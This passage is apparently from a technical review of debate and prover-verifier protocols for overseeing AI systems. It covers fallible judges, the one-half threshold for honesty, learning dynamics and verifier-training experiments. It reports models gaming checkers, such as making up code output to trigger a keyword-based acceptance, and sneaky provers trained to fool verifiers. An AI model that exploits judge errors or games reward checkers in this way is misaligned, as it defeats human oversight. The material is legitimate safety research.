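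The single-prover protocols that Chen and colleagues propose in *How to Avoid Debate* apply to a fixed computation that puts some questions to a person. The simplest one for human judgment relies on spot checks. If ε is a share of wrong answers that cannot change the result, it runs as follows:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation, lists every question and answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list.
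2. It then gives a short proof that it knows a list with this fingerprint, and that the computation ends in "yes" with these answers.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint, and the verifier puts each question to a person.

The fingerprint replaces the rival used in other protocols, because it stops the prover from changing its answers once it knows which ones the verifier will check. Errors do not matter if they affect at most a share ε of the answers. If the share is larger, the sample misses all the wrong answers with probability at most e^−2, or about 14%.

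Chen and colleagues have other versions that make different assumptions. The table leaves out constants and slowly growing factors.

| Condition | Liars it stops | Questions to the outside source |
|---|---|---|
| A share ε of wrong answers cannot change the result | All, whatever their computing power | L/ε, if questions build on earlier answers through L levels |
| The same | Those limited to polynomial time | 1/ε |
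| The answers follow a polynomial of low degree | Those limited to polynomial time | 1 |

One question is enough in the last row because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. If the prover falsifies even one answer, the polynomial through its answers differs from the true one almost everywhere, so a check at a random point will very likely expose the error. But that point usually matches no real question, so a person could not supply the correct value there. The method suits a database whose keeper can calculate the values at these extra points.

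For human judgment, the condition on ε is close to the one on sensitivity. Li and colleagues point out that the ε condition amounts to sampling all the answers equally. In the vote among 99 studies, a verifier that checks one study at random finds a lie with probability 17/99, or 17%, compared with 26% if it picks from only the 66 that matter. The gap widens with depth. In a five-level tree of such votes, a liar has to falsify about one leaf in 6,700, so a verifier that samples 2/ε answers has to ask about 13,400 questions. The prover also has to answer all 9.5 billion questions before it can send the fingerprint.

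Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy might make many tasks robust, such as by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but does less against a prover that chooses where to lie. If 99 answers must all be "yes", one false answer changes the result. If three people answer each question, it takes two false answers out of 297. That is a smaller share, so this simple kind of redundancy makes the lie harder to find.

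The verifier must also hold a full description of the computation before it begins. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out tasks that people do not know how to do. In the recursive debates, the parties agree only on the rule for combining answers, and Alice works out the sub-claims as she goes. Li and colleagues consider an AI agent that has carried out a whole research project in social science. Nobody could have written down beforehand which of its choices would need defending, or with what evidence.

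## Judges that make mistakes

The sampling debate of Li and colleagues ends with a person judging one last claim, and its guarantee assumes that this judgment is right. With ρ = 4 and five levels, a lying Alice may have to defend a false last claim in only one debate in 1,024. If the person gets 1% of these last claims wrong at random, an honest Alice loses 1% of her debates and a lying one loses about 1.1%. A verifier that runs 4,700 debates, which is enough with a perfect judge, and rejects an answer after a single loss would then reject nearly every true answer. To tell true answers from false ones with 99% confidence by counting losses, it would need roughly 245,000 debates.

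That takes a lot of resources, but an honest prover still wins more often than a lying one. This may not hold if a prover can learn a pattern in the judge's errors.

### Random errors and exploitable ones

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on the question or on something in the answer, such as a keyword. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, adds that a systematic false acceptance is exploitable if the model can produce whatever triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that behavior.

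Egashira and colleagues trained small language models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker whose errors they controlled. Random errors mostly slowed the training. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. The model had learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model opened its answers with that word but still did most of the arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

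The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first, because training made the rare trigger common. UK AISI relies on the same distinction in its safety case for debate. It expects random errors to average out over training and treats only systematic errors as a threat.

### A game with a fallible judge

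Suppose one debater defends the right answer to a yes-or-no question and the other defends the wrong one. The honest debater can give a detailed proof or a short summary. The liar can tell a simple lie or a tangled one. The invented numbers in this illustration are the judge's chances of siding with the truth:

| | Simple lie | Tangled lie |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed proof | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Short summary | 0.60 | 0.55 |

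The game is zero-sum, and the tangled lie is better for the liar whether the honest debater gives a detailed proof or a short summary. The honest debater's best reply is the short summary, so under optimal play the judge sides with the truth 55% of the time. Testing this judge only on detailed proofs and simple lies would show an accuracy of 90%.

Random errors would not change how the debaters play. If the judge also reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, each entry p becomes 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p). The tangled lie and the short summary remain the best choices. The value of the game falls from 0.55 to 0.53, so the truth still wins more than half the time.

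If the last entry drops from 0.55 to 0.45, perhaps because the judge finds tangled lies slightly more convincing on some topic, the debaters' best choices stay the same but the value becomes 0.45. A debater that can choose its answer, with its opponent having to take the other side, then wins 45% of the time by telling the truth and 55% of the time by lying.

### The one-half threshold

The same threshold applies if both debaters choose their answers freely. Let v be the value of the game for the side that defends the truth. If both give the same answer, that answer becomes the verdict and a coin toss picks the winner. A debater's chances of winning are then:

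| | Opponent tells the truth | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Debater tells the truth | 1/2 | v |
| Debater lies | 1 − v | 1/2 |

Each debater's dominant strategy is to tell the truth if v is above 1/2 and to lie if v is below 1/2. At v = 0.45, both debaters lie, so neither defends the right answer and the verdict is always wrong.

Repeating a debate and taking the majority verdict amplifies the judge's tendency to be right or wrong. If sides are fixed, debates are independent, and each verdict is right with probability v, the majority verdict of about 540 debates is right 99% of the time at v = 0.55 but only 1% of the time at v = 0.45.

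*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar threshold for a single model that learns from a checker with random errors. The model improves if the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and gets worse if it accepts wrong answers more often. The condition for a valid protocol is the same, except that it uses worst-case error rates instead of average ones.

For honesty to be a debater's best strategy on every question, v has to exceed 1/2 on each kind of question that the debaters can recognise. Suppose v is 0.90 on 80% of questions and 0.45 on the other 20%. The judge then sides with the truth 81% of the time if the debaters are honest, and a debater that cannot tell the two kinds apart does best by always being honest, but one that can will lie on the 20% where v is 0.45.

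Human judges may sometimes be close to the threshold. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates between language models about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as padding, jargon or a logical fallacy. These devices moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right.

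The judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won 63% of the time when telling the truth and 59% when lying, while the second speaker won 41% and 37%. Telling the truth raised either speaker's win rate by only four percentage points, so a liar who used these devices could win more often than an honest opponent who spoke plainly.

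But an honest debater could use the same devices, and Liu and colleagues did not test debates in which both sides used them. They also kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge. Each of their four stories had a single speaking order, so part of the gap between 63% and 41% may come from the stories themselves.

### What wrong verdicts cost a learner

Debaters in training do not know in advance which arguments the judge will accept. Lechner and colleagues study debaters that have to learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts on a stream of questions. They define the debate learning dimension, d, as the number of mistakes that the best deterministic pair of cooperating debaters makes in the worst case when every verdict is reliable. They then study the case where up to k verdicts are corrupt.

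For every d, there is a class of possible judges for which k corrupt verdicts force any learner to make on the order of k times d mistakes. The construction repeats the same yes-or-no question and has 4d possible arguments. Exactly one argument proves the answer if it is yes, and none does if it is no. Each debate tests two arguments.

If d = 5, there are 20 arguments, and ten debates with reliable verdicts test them all. A learner that alternates between answering yes and no during these debates makes at most five mistakes. If an adversary can hide ten successes by reversing the verdict, an argument has to fail 11 times before the learner can rule it out. The tests then take 110 debates and can lead to 55 mistakes. A better learner can improve on this only by a constant factor.

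The matching upper bound holds for every class with a finite d. Lechner and colleagues give cooperating debaters a randomised strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average:

1. Run 4k copies of the learner that does best when all verdicts are reliable.
2. Give the answer that most copies propose.
3. Pick one copy at random, use its arguments in the debate, and show the verdict only to that copy.

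Each corrupt verdict reaches only one copy, so at least 3k of the 4k copies never receive one. When the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of those have received only reliable verdicts. The strategy therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a wrong copy that has received only reliable verdicts. Each copy can be picked in this situation at most d times, which gives at most 4kd such picks in total, so the majority is wrong at most 4 × 4kd = 16kd times on average.

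Ordinary online learning tolerates corruption much better. In that setting, the learner sees the right label after each guess, and if k of these labels are corrupted, it makes at most k + O(√(kL) + L) mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension, which plays the role of d. If 1% of a million labels are corrupted and L is 5, the learner makes about 10,230 mistakes, ignoring constants. This is an error rate of 1.02%, and the rate approaches 1% as the stream grows. In the debate with 20 arguments, the alternating learner would make about 50,000 mistakes if an adversary could corrupt 1% of a million verdicts, and its error rate would stay near 5% however long the stream was.

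The difference arises because debaters learn only whether a particular argument succeeded and never see the right answer. If the judge wrongly rejects a few arguments, the debaters may have to test every argument again.

Errors that all favour the same wrong answer can make a judge's verdicts useless, even if the errors occur at random times. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, each question allows four pairs of arguments, and three of them lead to the right verdict. Debaters that pick pairs at random and answer with the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they face. But if a random third of the verdicts are always wrong, the right verdict appears with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so the verdicts carry no information and every strategy is wrong half the time.

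The lower bounds come from classes built to be difficult, so real questions may be easier. The upper bound holds only when the debaters cooperate to learn the truth, so it doesn't cover debaters that try to beat each other.

### Abstention

A judge could decline to rule when it is unsure, but this helps only if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and current AI judges often can't. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of AI judges based on the way people adjudicate wargames, judges could signal uncertainty by reporting a confidence below 0.4, but none did so in 1,511 rulings. Disagreement within a panel was no better as a warning, since rulings flipped 9.1% of the time when the panel was nearly agreed and 10.5% when it was most divided.

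*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a case that no confidence threshold can catch: the judge is confident, but there is evidence both for and against a claim the answer depends on. The paper proposes a separate controller that examines the structure of the evidence and decides whether to release the verdict.

The rewards for an abstention also matter. Suppose the judge in the matrix abstains whenever it meets a tangled lie, and each debater then gets half a win. Every entry in that column becomes 0.5, so a debater can always get a draw by telling a tangled lie, and honesty has no advantage. Prover-estimator debate avoids rewarding the liar by giving no answer to questions without a stable argument.

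### Several independent judges

If judges err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote is more accurate than any one of them. A panel of nine such judges, each with an accuracy of 0.55, is right 62% of the time. If each judge's accuracy on a question is only 0.45, the panel is right 38% of the time, and adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise that above one half.

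A majority vote among judges with different weaknesses can be more reliable than a single judge. Suppose that each of three judges always falls for a different kind of lie and is otherwise right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A liar who can use only one kind of lie will always fool one judge, but the panel is still right when the other two are, which is 81% of the time. If the same lie fools all three judges, the panel is no better than one judge.

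AI judges tend to share weaknesses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two related tasks, the best member beat the panel. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Human annotators were more independent, equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

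Panels of people have also done better in debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of individual people from 41.3% to 57.6%, and that of a weighted vote among several people from 45.8% to 65.3%. The panel therefore gained only about three points more than individuals did. No panel method significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges. The debaters were not trained against these judges, so the experiment does not show how a panel would hold up against arguments designed to fool it.

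### Restricting the questions

Designers could use debate only for questions on which the judge is reliable, but they would have to know which questions those are. UK AISI suggests letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives its judge a narrow rule of this kind for mathematics. The judge must count a solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, because the debater might have invented the theorem.

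*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that people are wrong on an unknown set of questions that makes up at most a share ε of the total, and lets Bob overrule the judge on up to that share. With unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors. A list of everything Bob would overrule could be too long to write, so the post suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate starts. The verifier can ask this copy sample questions to check that it does not overrule too many.

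Deciding which questions to count is difficult. People may be wrong on only 1% of everyday questions, but debaters can steer towards strange questions that people usually get wrong. If the verifier measures Bob's allowance on everyday questions, Bob may be able to overrule every answer in a debate about something unusual, and Alice would lose even when she is right.

A commenter on the post asked how anyone could check ε without knowing the right answers. One reply was to compare ordinary judgments with those of larger expert teams that take more time. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly. This second method chooses ε for usefulness rather than safety.

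*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) proposes testing before deployment whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in three of the paper's five pairings of models on code and logic puzzles, and in those three a critic cut the judge's false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic made no difference. Five pairings is a small sample, and a test with debaters that have not learned to exploit the judge may measure only the 0.90 in the matrix and not the 0.45.

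Restriction also excludes many of the questions people most want help with. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that research on making AI safe involves many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

### Training the judge

Better training can raise the value of the game if it makes the judge more accurate on the arguments that debaters end up using. In the matrix, raising the judge's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 on detailed proofs and simple lies would change nothing, but raising the last entry from 0.45 to 0.55 would make honesty the better strategy. This assumes that debaters will not then find a new kind of lie that the training missed.

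Gupta and Joshi collect evidence that gives reason to doubt this. In one study, verifiers that write out an assessment were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, even after extra training for the task. Verifiers that only classify an answer as right or wrong resisted the same patterns. In another study, a verifier without access to the right answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Training can also shift errors from one type to the other. One trained model accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

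According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debaters trained against a weaker model have learned to exploit its errors, so a judge may also need retraining as the debaters improve.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who explained their verdicts. Telling judges to focus on such evidence might make them more accurate, but the finding is only a correlation, and nobody has yet tested this guidance.

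## Whether learning reaches the honest equilibrium

When people retrain a judge to keep up with its debaters, the judge and the debaters learn at the same time. This creates two learning problems, which papers on prover-verifier games often treat as one. The verifier has to learn a protocol, meaning rules that give the provers a reason to be useful, while the provers have to learn what the verifier accepts. The provers have to do this even if the verifier never changes.

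### A verifier that anticipates its provers

A neural network usually learns by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the network's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower it. A verifier trained this way can learn the wrong strategy if the calculation treats the provers' behaviour as fixed.

Suppose the verifier chooses w, the share of the prover's steps that it spot-checks, and the prover chooses e, the share of steps that it writes out carefully. Their losses are:

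- Verifier's loss = (1 − e) + w²
- Prover's loss = e²/2 − we

Careless steps by the prover hurt the verifier, but checking for them takes effort. Taking care also requires effort from the prover, and it benefits the prover more when the verifier checks more often. If e is the prover's level of care and w is how often the verifier checks, the prover's best response is e = w.

If e stays fixed, every cut in w lowers the verifier's loss, so ordinary gradient descent reduces the checks to zero. The prover then takes no care, and the verifier's loss is 1. A verifier that accounts for the prover's response instead minimizes 1 − w + w², which reaches its lowest value, 0.75, at w = 1/2.

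Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, analyse a gradient that includes this foresight. Write v and p for the weights of the verifier and the prover, and L_v and L_p for their losses:

Corrected gradient = ∂L_v/∂v − (∂L_v/∂p) (∂²L_p/∂p²)⁻¹ (∂²L_p/∂p∂v)

The term before the minus sign is the ordinary gradient. The rest corrects for the prover's response. It multiplies the effect of the prover's weights on the verifier's loss by how much the prover's best response shifts when the verifier changes. In the example, the four quantities are 2w, −1, 1 and −1, so the corrected gradient is 2w − 1 and learning stops at w = 1/2.

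The formula assumes that the prover has found its best response, so the prover has to learn faster than the verifier. In one simulation, Fiez and colleagues gave the leader a step size of 1/k at step k and the follower a step size of 1/k^(2/3). The follower's step size is 10 times the leader's at step 1,000 and 100 times the leader's at step one million.

A fast prover is not enough. Even if e always equals w, a verifier without the correction still cuts its checks to zero. The correction matters because the game between a prover and a verifier is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game it would vanish, because once the prover has minimised its own loss, small changes in its weights no longer change either player's loss.

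### Approximating the correction

The factor (∂²L_p/∂p²)⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix with one entry for every pair of the prover's weights. For a prover with a billion weights, the matrix has 10^18 entries. Hammond and Adam-Day call the calculation intractable for large provers, so a practical method has to approximate it.

Fiez and colleagues use an iterative method that finds only the product they need, without writing out the matrix. Five iterations were enough for the small image-generating networks they trained. They also add a constant η to the diagonal of the Hessian, because otherwise it would often be nearly impossible to invert. A larger η makes the inversion safer but shrinks the correction.

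LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) is cheaper. It replaces the inverse Hessian with the prover's learning rate, as if the prover were going to take just one more step. In the spot-check example, these shortcuts have a large effect:

| Method | Stand-in for the inverse Hessian | Share of steps the verifier ends up checking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact correction | 1 | 50% |
| Constant η = 1 added | 1/2 | 25% |
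| LOLA, prover's learning rate 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| No correction | 0 | 0% |

LOLA settles here at a point that is neither a Nash nor a Stackelberg equilibrium, a possibility that Fiez and colleagues point out in general. It may also fail to converge. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, a blend of LOLA and LookAhead, an older method that predicts the opponent's next step without trying to influence it, converges locally if all players use it. But this guarantee covers stable points in general, so it doesn't ensure that the players reach one that is best for a verifier that leads.

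### What convergence does not promise

Fiez and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, learning that gets close enough to a stable Stackelberg equilibrium will very probably stay near it. But this equilibrium may be only local. Outside zero-sum games, learning can also cycle forever or settle at a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Babbling can also be a problem in training, even though commitment rules it out in theory. Suppose training starts with a verifier that ignores all messages and a prover that sends nothing informative. The ordinary gradient is zero because using these messages would not improve the verifier's performance. With the constant η added, the correction is also zero, because changing the messages doesn't affect a verifier that ignores them. Both networks then stay where they are unless random noise pushes them towards a useful protocol.

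With several provers, Fiez and colleagues need a further assumption, which they call somewhat strong. For every strategy of the verifier, the provers must have exactly one equilibrium among themselves, and learning must lead them to it. A judge that tosses a coin whenever two debaters agree violates this assumption, because the debaters can settle on either the truth or a shared lie.

Hammond and Adam-Day match valid protocols with global equilibria under worst-case losses, so reaching a local equilibrium under average losses doesn't establish that a protocol is valid. They also acknowledge that their experiments did not use the Stackelberg methods they describe.

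### Provers that have to discover the judge

The corrected gradient takes for granted that the provers find their best response. Lechner and colleagues ask whether they can, and hold the judge fixed. Alice and Bob debate a stream of yes-or-no questions. They know a set of possible judges but not which of them they face. Each round has three steps:

1. A question arrives, and Alice gives an answer.
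2. Alice and Bob take turns presenting arguments, she for her answer and he against it.
3. The judge gives a verdict of yes or no, which both debaters see.

The right answer is the verdict Alice can get from the judge no matter how Bob replies. The actual verdict can differ if one of them argued badly.

Alice makes a mistake whenever her answer is wrong. Her loss is the number of rounds in which the verdict differs from her answer, and Bob's loss is the number in which it matches. A debater's regret is the number of lost rounds that the debater could have won. Alice could have won every round if she had known the judge, so her regret equals her loss. Bob can't win a round in which Alice gives the right answer and defends it so well that no reply would change the verdict. Lechner and colleagues call such a round irrefutable.

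The total number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two regrets. Suppose there are T rounds, of which U are irrefutable:

1. Alice makes no mistakes in irrefutable rounds, so mistakes ≤ T − U.
2. Exactly one debater loses each round, so T = Alice's loss + Bob's loss.
3. Therefore, mistakes ≤ Alice's loss + (Bob's loss − U) = Alice's regret + Bob's regret.

If Alice loses 6 of 100 rounds, Bob loses the other 94. If 90 of the 100 rounds were irrefutable, Bob's regret is 4, and Alice gave at most 10 wrong answers.

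### A critic that stops trying

A further example from Lechner and colleagues shows why it matters that the proof subtracts U from Bob's loss. Suppose the question in every round is whether a certain program is correct. Alice can show the judge either a test log or a code review. One of them is decisive, but neither debater knows which. If Alice shows the decisive one, the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob says. If she shows the other, the judge repeats Bob's opinion.

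Alice picks an answer and a piece of evidence at random. She keeps this combination for as long as she wins, and switches to an untried one when she loses. What happens next depends on Bob:

| Alice's combination | Bob agrees with her | Bob contradicts her |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, decisive evidence | She wins and keeps it | She wins and keeps it |
| Right answer, other evidence | She wins and keeps it | She loses and drops it |
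| Wrong answer, decisive evidence | She loses and drops it | She loses and drops it |
| Wrong answer, other evidence | She wins and keeps it | She loses and drops it |

Now suppose Bob wants to minimise his worst-case loss. In the worst case, Alice is irrefutable in every round and Bob loses them all, whatever he does, so every strategy is equally good by this standard, including always agreeing with Alice. Suppose he does always agree. With probability 1/4, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the evidence that is not decisive, and then she is wrong forever. She can also reach this combination on her second try, which raises the probability that she gets stuck on the wrong answer to 1/3. Over 1,000 rounds, she makes about 333 mistakes on average.

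A Bob who minimises regret contradicts Alice every time. She wins only by giving the right answer with the decisive evidence, and she tries an average of 1.5 other combinations of answer and evidence before she finds it. Some of those losses come from giving bad evidence for the right answer, so she gives only one wrong answer on average, however many rounds follow.

Ordinary training rarely optimises for the worst case. Rewarding Bob for winning the debates that actually take place gives him a reason to contradict Alice whenever he can win, but this reason weakens as Alice improves. Suppose 99% of her answers are irrefutable and Bob cannot tell in advance which ones are not. A serious attempt at refutation then succeeds at most 1% of the time. If the effort outweighs 1% of the value of a win, Bob does better by always agreeing, and the judge then accepts Alice's remaining false answers too.

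### Opponents and partners

Lechner and colleagues also compare opposed debaters with cooperating ones, who share the goal of making few mistakes. In their example, the judge always decides one special question correctly, whatever anyone argues. There are also infinitely many numbered questions, and the right answer to each is no. For each numbered question, Alice can secure that verdict by choosing the right one of two pieces of evidence, but which one is right varies unpredictably. If she chooses the other, Bob can get the judge to say yes.

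If every round brings a new numbered question, Alice cannot expect to win more than half the rounds against a Bob who contradicts her. The lowest worst-case regret she can guarantee is therefore T/2, and any strategy whose regret never exceeds this counts as optimal. One such strategy keeps guessing at random on the special question even after the first verdict reveals the answer. If the special question comes up in every round, an Alice who uses this strategy is wrong half the time. Cooperating debaters answer no to every numbered question and remember the verdict on the special one, so they make at most one mistake.

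This example shows that the best possible worst-case regret does not guarantee few mistakes. Lechner and colleagues describe learning in such cases as impossible for adversarial debaters, but the example doesn't support that claim. An Alice who remembers the first verdict has an equally low worst-case regret and makes at most one mistake against the same Bob.

Cooperating debaters have an advantage because they can choose arguments based on what the verdict will reveal. In the example with the test log and the code review, they need only two rounds to learn whether the program is correct. Alice shows a different piece of evidence in each round, and Bob says both times that the program is faulty. The decisive evidence produces a yes verdict if the program is correct, and both verdicts are no if it is faulty. Alice answers yes in the first round, and no in the second unless the first verdict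 was yes, so she makes at most one mistake.

No deterministic pair can guarantee fewer mistakes, so the debate learning dimension, d from the previous section, is 1. To calculate d in general, Lechner and colleagues imagine an opponent who chooses the questions and verdicts as the debate goes along, keeping all the verdicts consistent with at least one possible judge. Then d is the largest number of mistakes this opponent can force.

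Lechner and colleagues suggest that training with cooperating agents may be promising. But their cooperating debaters already want to avoid mistakes, and a trainer who doesn't know the right answers cannot reward avoiding mistakes directly. If the trainer instead rewards both debaters whenever the verdict matches Alice's answer, Bob's best strategy is to agree with her, and her false answers go uncorrected. The cooperative result is more useful as a measure of how much willing debaters could learn from a judge's verdicts, and it gives no reason to drop the opponent when training a model that may lie.

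### Debates too large to enumerate

Alice has had two pieces of evidence to choose from so far, but *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) considers debaters with N possible arguments, where N is too large to list. A debater's external regret is how far their total reward falls short of what the best single argument would have earned against the same opponent. If both players of a zero-sum game keep their average external regret below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from their average play, so their average play is close to a Nash equilibrium.

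Known methods keep this regret to the order of √(T ln N) after T debates, where N is the number of possible messages. For 1,000-bit messages, N is 2^1000, but ln N is only about 693. Ignoring constants, the average regret falls to 0.01 after about 7 million debates. The obstacle is computation, because standard methods keep a score for each of the 2^1000 messages.

Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the debater can consult an oracle, which finds the argument that would have done best against the opponent's past play. A capable language model might serve as one. Even with an exact oracle, the regret of an efficient method can grow with √N, which is 2^500 here. Always using the best argument so far is also risky because an opponent can predict it and prepare a rebuttal. The solution is an oracle that adds random noise to every argument's score before choosing. One call to this oracle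 per debate is enough to reach the √(T ln N) rate.

Chen and colleagues tried a loose version of this with GPT-3.5 in all three roles, on 100 reading-comprehension questions. Only the debaters could see the text. In one variant, the debaters saw the judge's probabilities with noise added. In another, they chose their words more randomly, and a third variant combined both changes. All three raised the share of correct verdicts, but only the combination's increase was statistically significant (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test). This is weak evidence, because the increase would not be significant after correcting for testing three variants. The models also did not learn from one debate to the next, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem.

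*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) uses the fact that most possible messages are nonsense. It assumes that r of the N arguments are good, and that each good argument earns more than any bad one, whatever the opponent says. Its method keeps a short list of candidates and repeatedly queries the oracle for the best reply to the opponent's play, weighted by how often the debater used each candidate. Bad arguments never join the list because the best reply is always a good one.

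The method also limits swap regret, which is how much a debater could have gained by replacing every use of each argument with a better one. This is a stricter test than external regret, and it matters if the debaters' interests are not exactly opposed. The bound is on the order of √(T r³ ln r) and does not depend on N. With 20 good arguments, reaching an average swap regret of 0.1 takes about 2.4 million debates, again ignoring constants. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may be too restrictive outside debate and that nobody has yet scaled the method to language models.

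If the debaters' interests partly coincide, learning may also fail to settle on the best of several equilibria. *DICE* (2026) models a proposer and a critic that both hedge instead of committing to the joint strategy that would serve them best. Under its assumptions, the total payoff they lose relative to that strategy grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This problem does not arise in a zero-sum debate, because each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium.

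The no-regret guarantees apply to average play over all of training. The debaters may keep cycling through arguments, so the last version can be far from equilibrium even if the average is close to it. A developer who wanted the guarantee would have to save earlier versions and pick one at random for each debate.

These methods also take the payoffs as fixed and, as Lechner and colleagues point out, assume that the equilibrium answer is correct. Low regret means only that a debater has learned to win, which it does by lying if the judge favours lies.

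## Experiments in which the verifier learns

Training a prover to win is useful only if the verifier rewards the truth, so several groups have trained the verifier as well. This requires questions with known answers, because the verifier's loss depends on whether its verdict is right. The groups hope the trained verifier will also judge well when nobody knows the answer.

### Small tasks and school mathematics

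Anil and colleagues began with the small game from their proof, in which the prover receives an input of 0 or 1 and either reports it or hides it by sending another symbol. They proved that if both players learn at the same time by gradient descent, with suitable learning rates, the verifier learns to accept only the message "1". If the prover moves first, it learns to hide the input, as expected from the flood-the-zone argument. In simulations, small networks reached the good protocol when they took turns learning, with five verifier updates for each prover update.

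A verifier can do well in training only because its prover has some habit that gives away false claims, which a different prover would not share. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the trained verifier and kept training the prover against it, or searched directly for messages that would persuade it. This checks for a verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium, because the prover can look for its best response to a verifier that no longer changes. On this task and on the search for a coloured plus sign, the frozen verifiers still accepted every true claim and rejected at least 99% of false ones. Verifiers trained with a prover that always argued for the right answer also accepted every true claim, but rejected no false claims once a prover argued for them.

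*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* applied the game to language models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics. In each round, the researchers first trained a small verifier on solutions from earlier provers, half of which were correct. They then trained the large prover to write solutions that the verifier scored highly, correct ones in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The theory predicts that a verifier at equilibrium cannot be fooled, so fooling it should get harder as training approaches equilibrium.

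Verifiers smaller than the prover became harder to fool over successive rounds of training. The researchers tested this by training new sneaky provers to attack the verifiers from each round. From the second round on, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover of the same size can easily predict its mistakes.

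The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only right answers, the solutions became hard to follow. People made nearly twice as many errors on them as on less optimised solutions, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). When the helpful prover was trained with the game instead, people judged its solutions about as accurately as they had before training, but its performance improved only half as much. Kim and Lee put its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for training on right answers alone. The original paper calls this loss a "legibility tax".

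The paper's theorem assumes that a solution that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't. The reward that worked best broke this condition, because it gave −1 to every solution with a below-average score, whether or not the solution fitted the role. Training went less well with a reward that met the condition. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions then quickly took on different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

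### Matching graphs

Hammond and Adam-Day compared several games on the same tasks. In the first task, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs were the same apart from the labels on their points. Hammond and Adam-Day generated 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 points each. Half of the pairs matched, and a fifth of all pairs served as the test set. In their messages, the players named points in the graphs.

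They deliberately gave the verifier's network only two layers, while the prover's had five. Each layer lets a point gather information from its neighbours, so two layers carry information only from points up to two links away. The standard Weisfeiler–Leman test compares graphs in much the same way, and 70% of the non-matching pairs needed more than two rounds of it to tell apart. The verifier could therefore recognise only the other 30% as non-matching. If it accepted all the remaining pairs, it would be right about 65% of the time on its own.

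The verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly in the nip game, which has one prover and several rounds. It did not improve in the one-message game of Anil and colleagues, in debate, or in mnip, which has two separated provers.

Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to the task. The verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. If the prover can name a similar point, the graphs probably match. One reply is weak evidence, but several can contradict each other. For example, if the verifier picks two linked points and the prover's counterparts are not linked, the replies cannot both be right. In the one-message game the verifier cannot ask questions, and with two provers the method is harder to learn.

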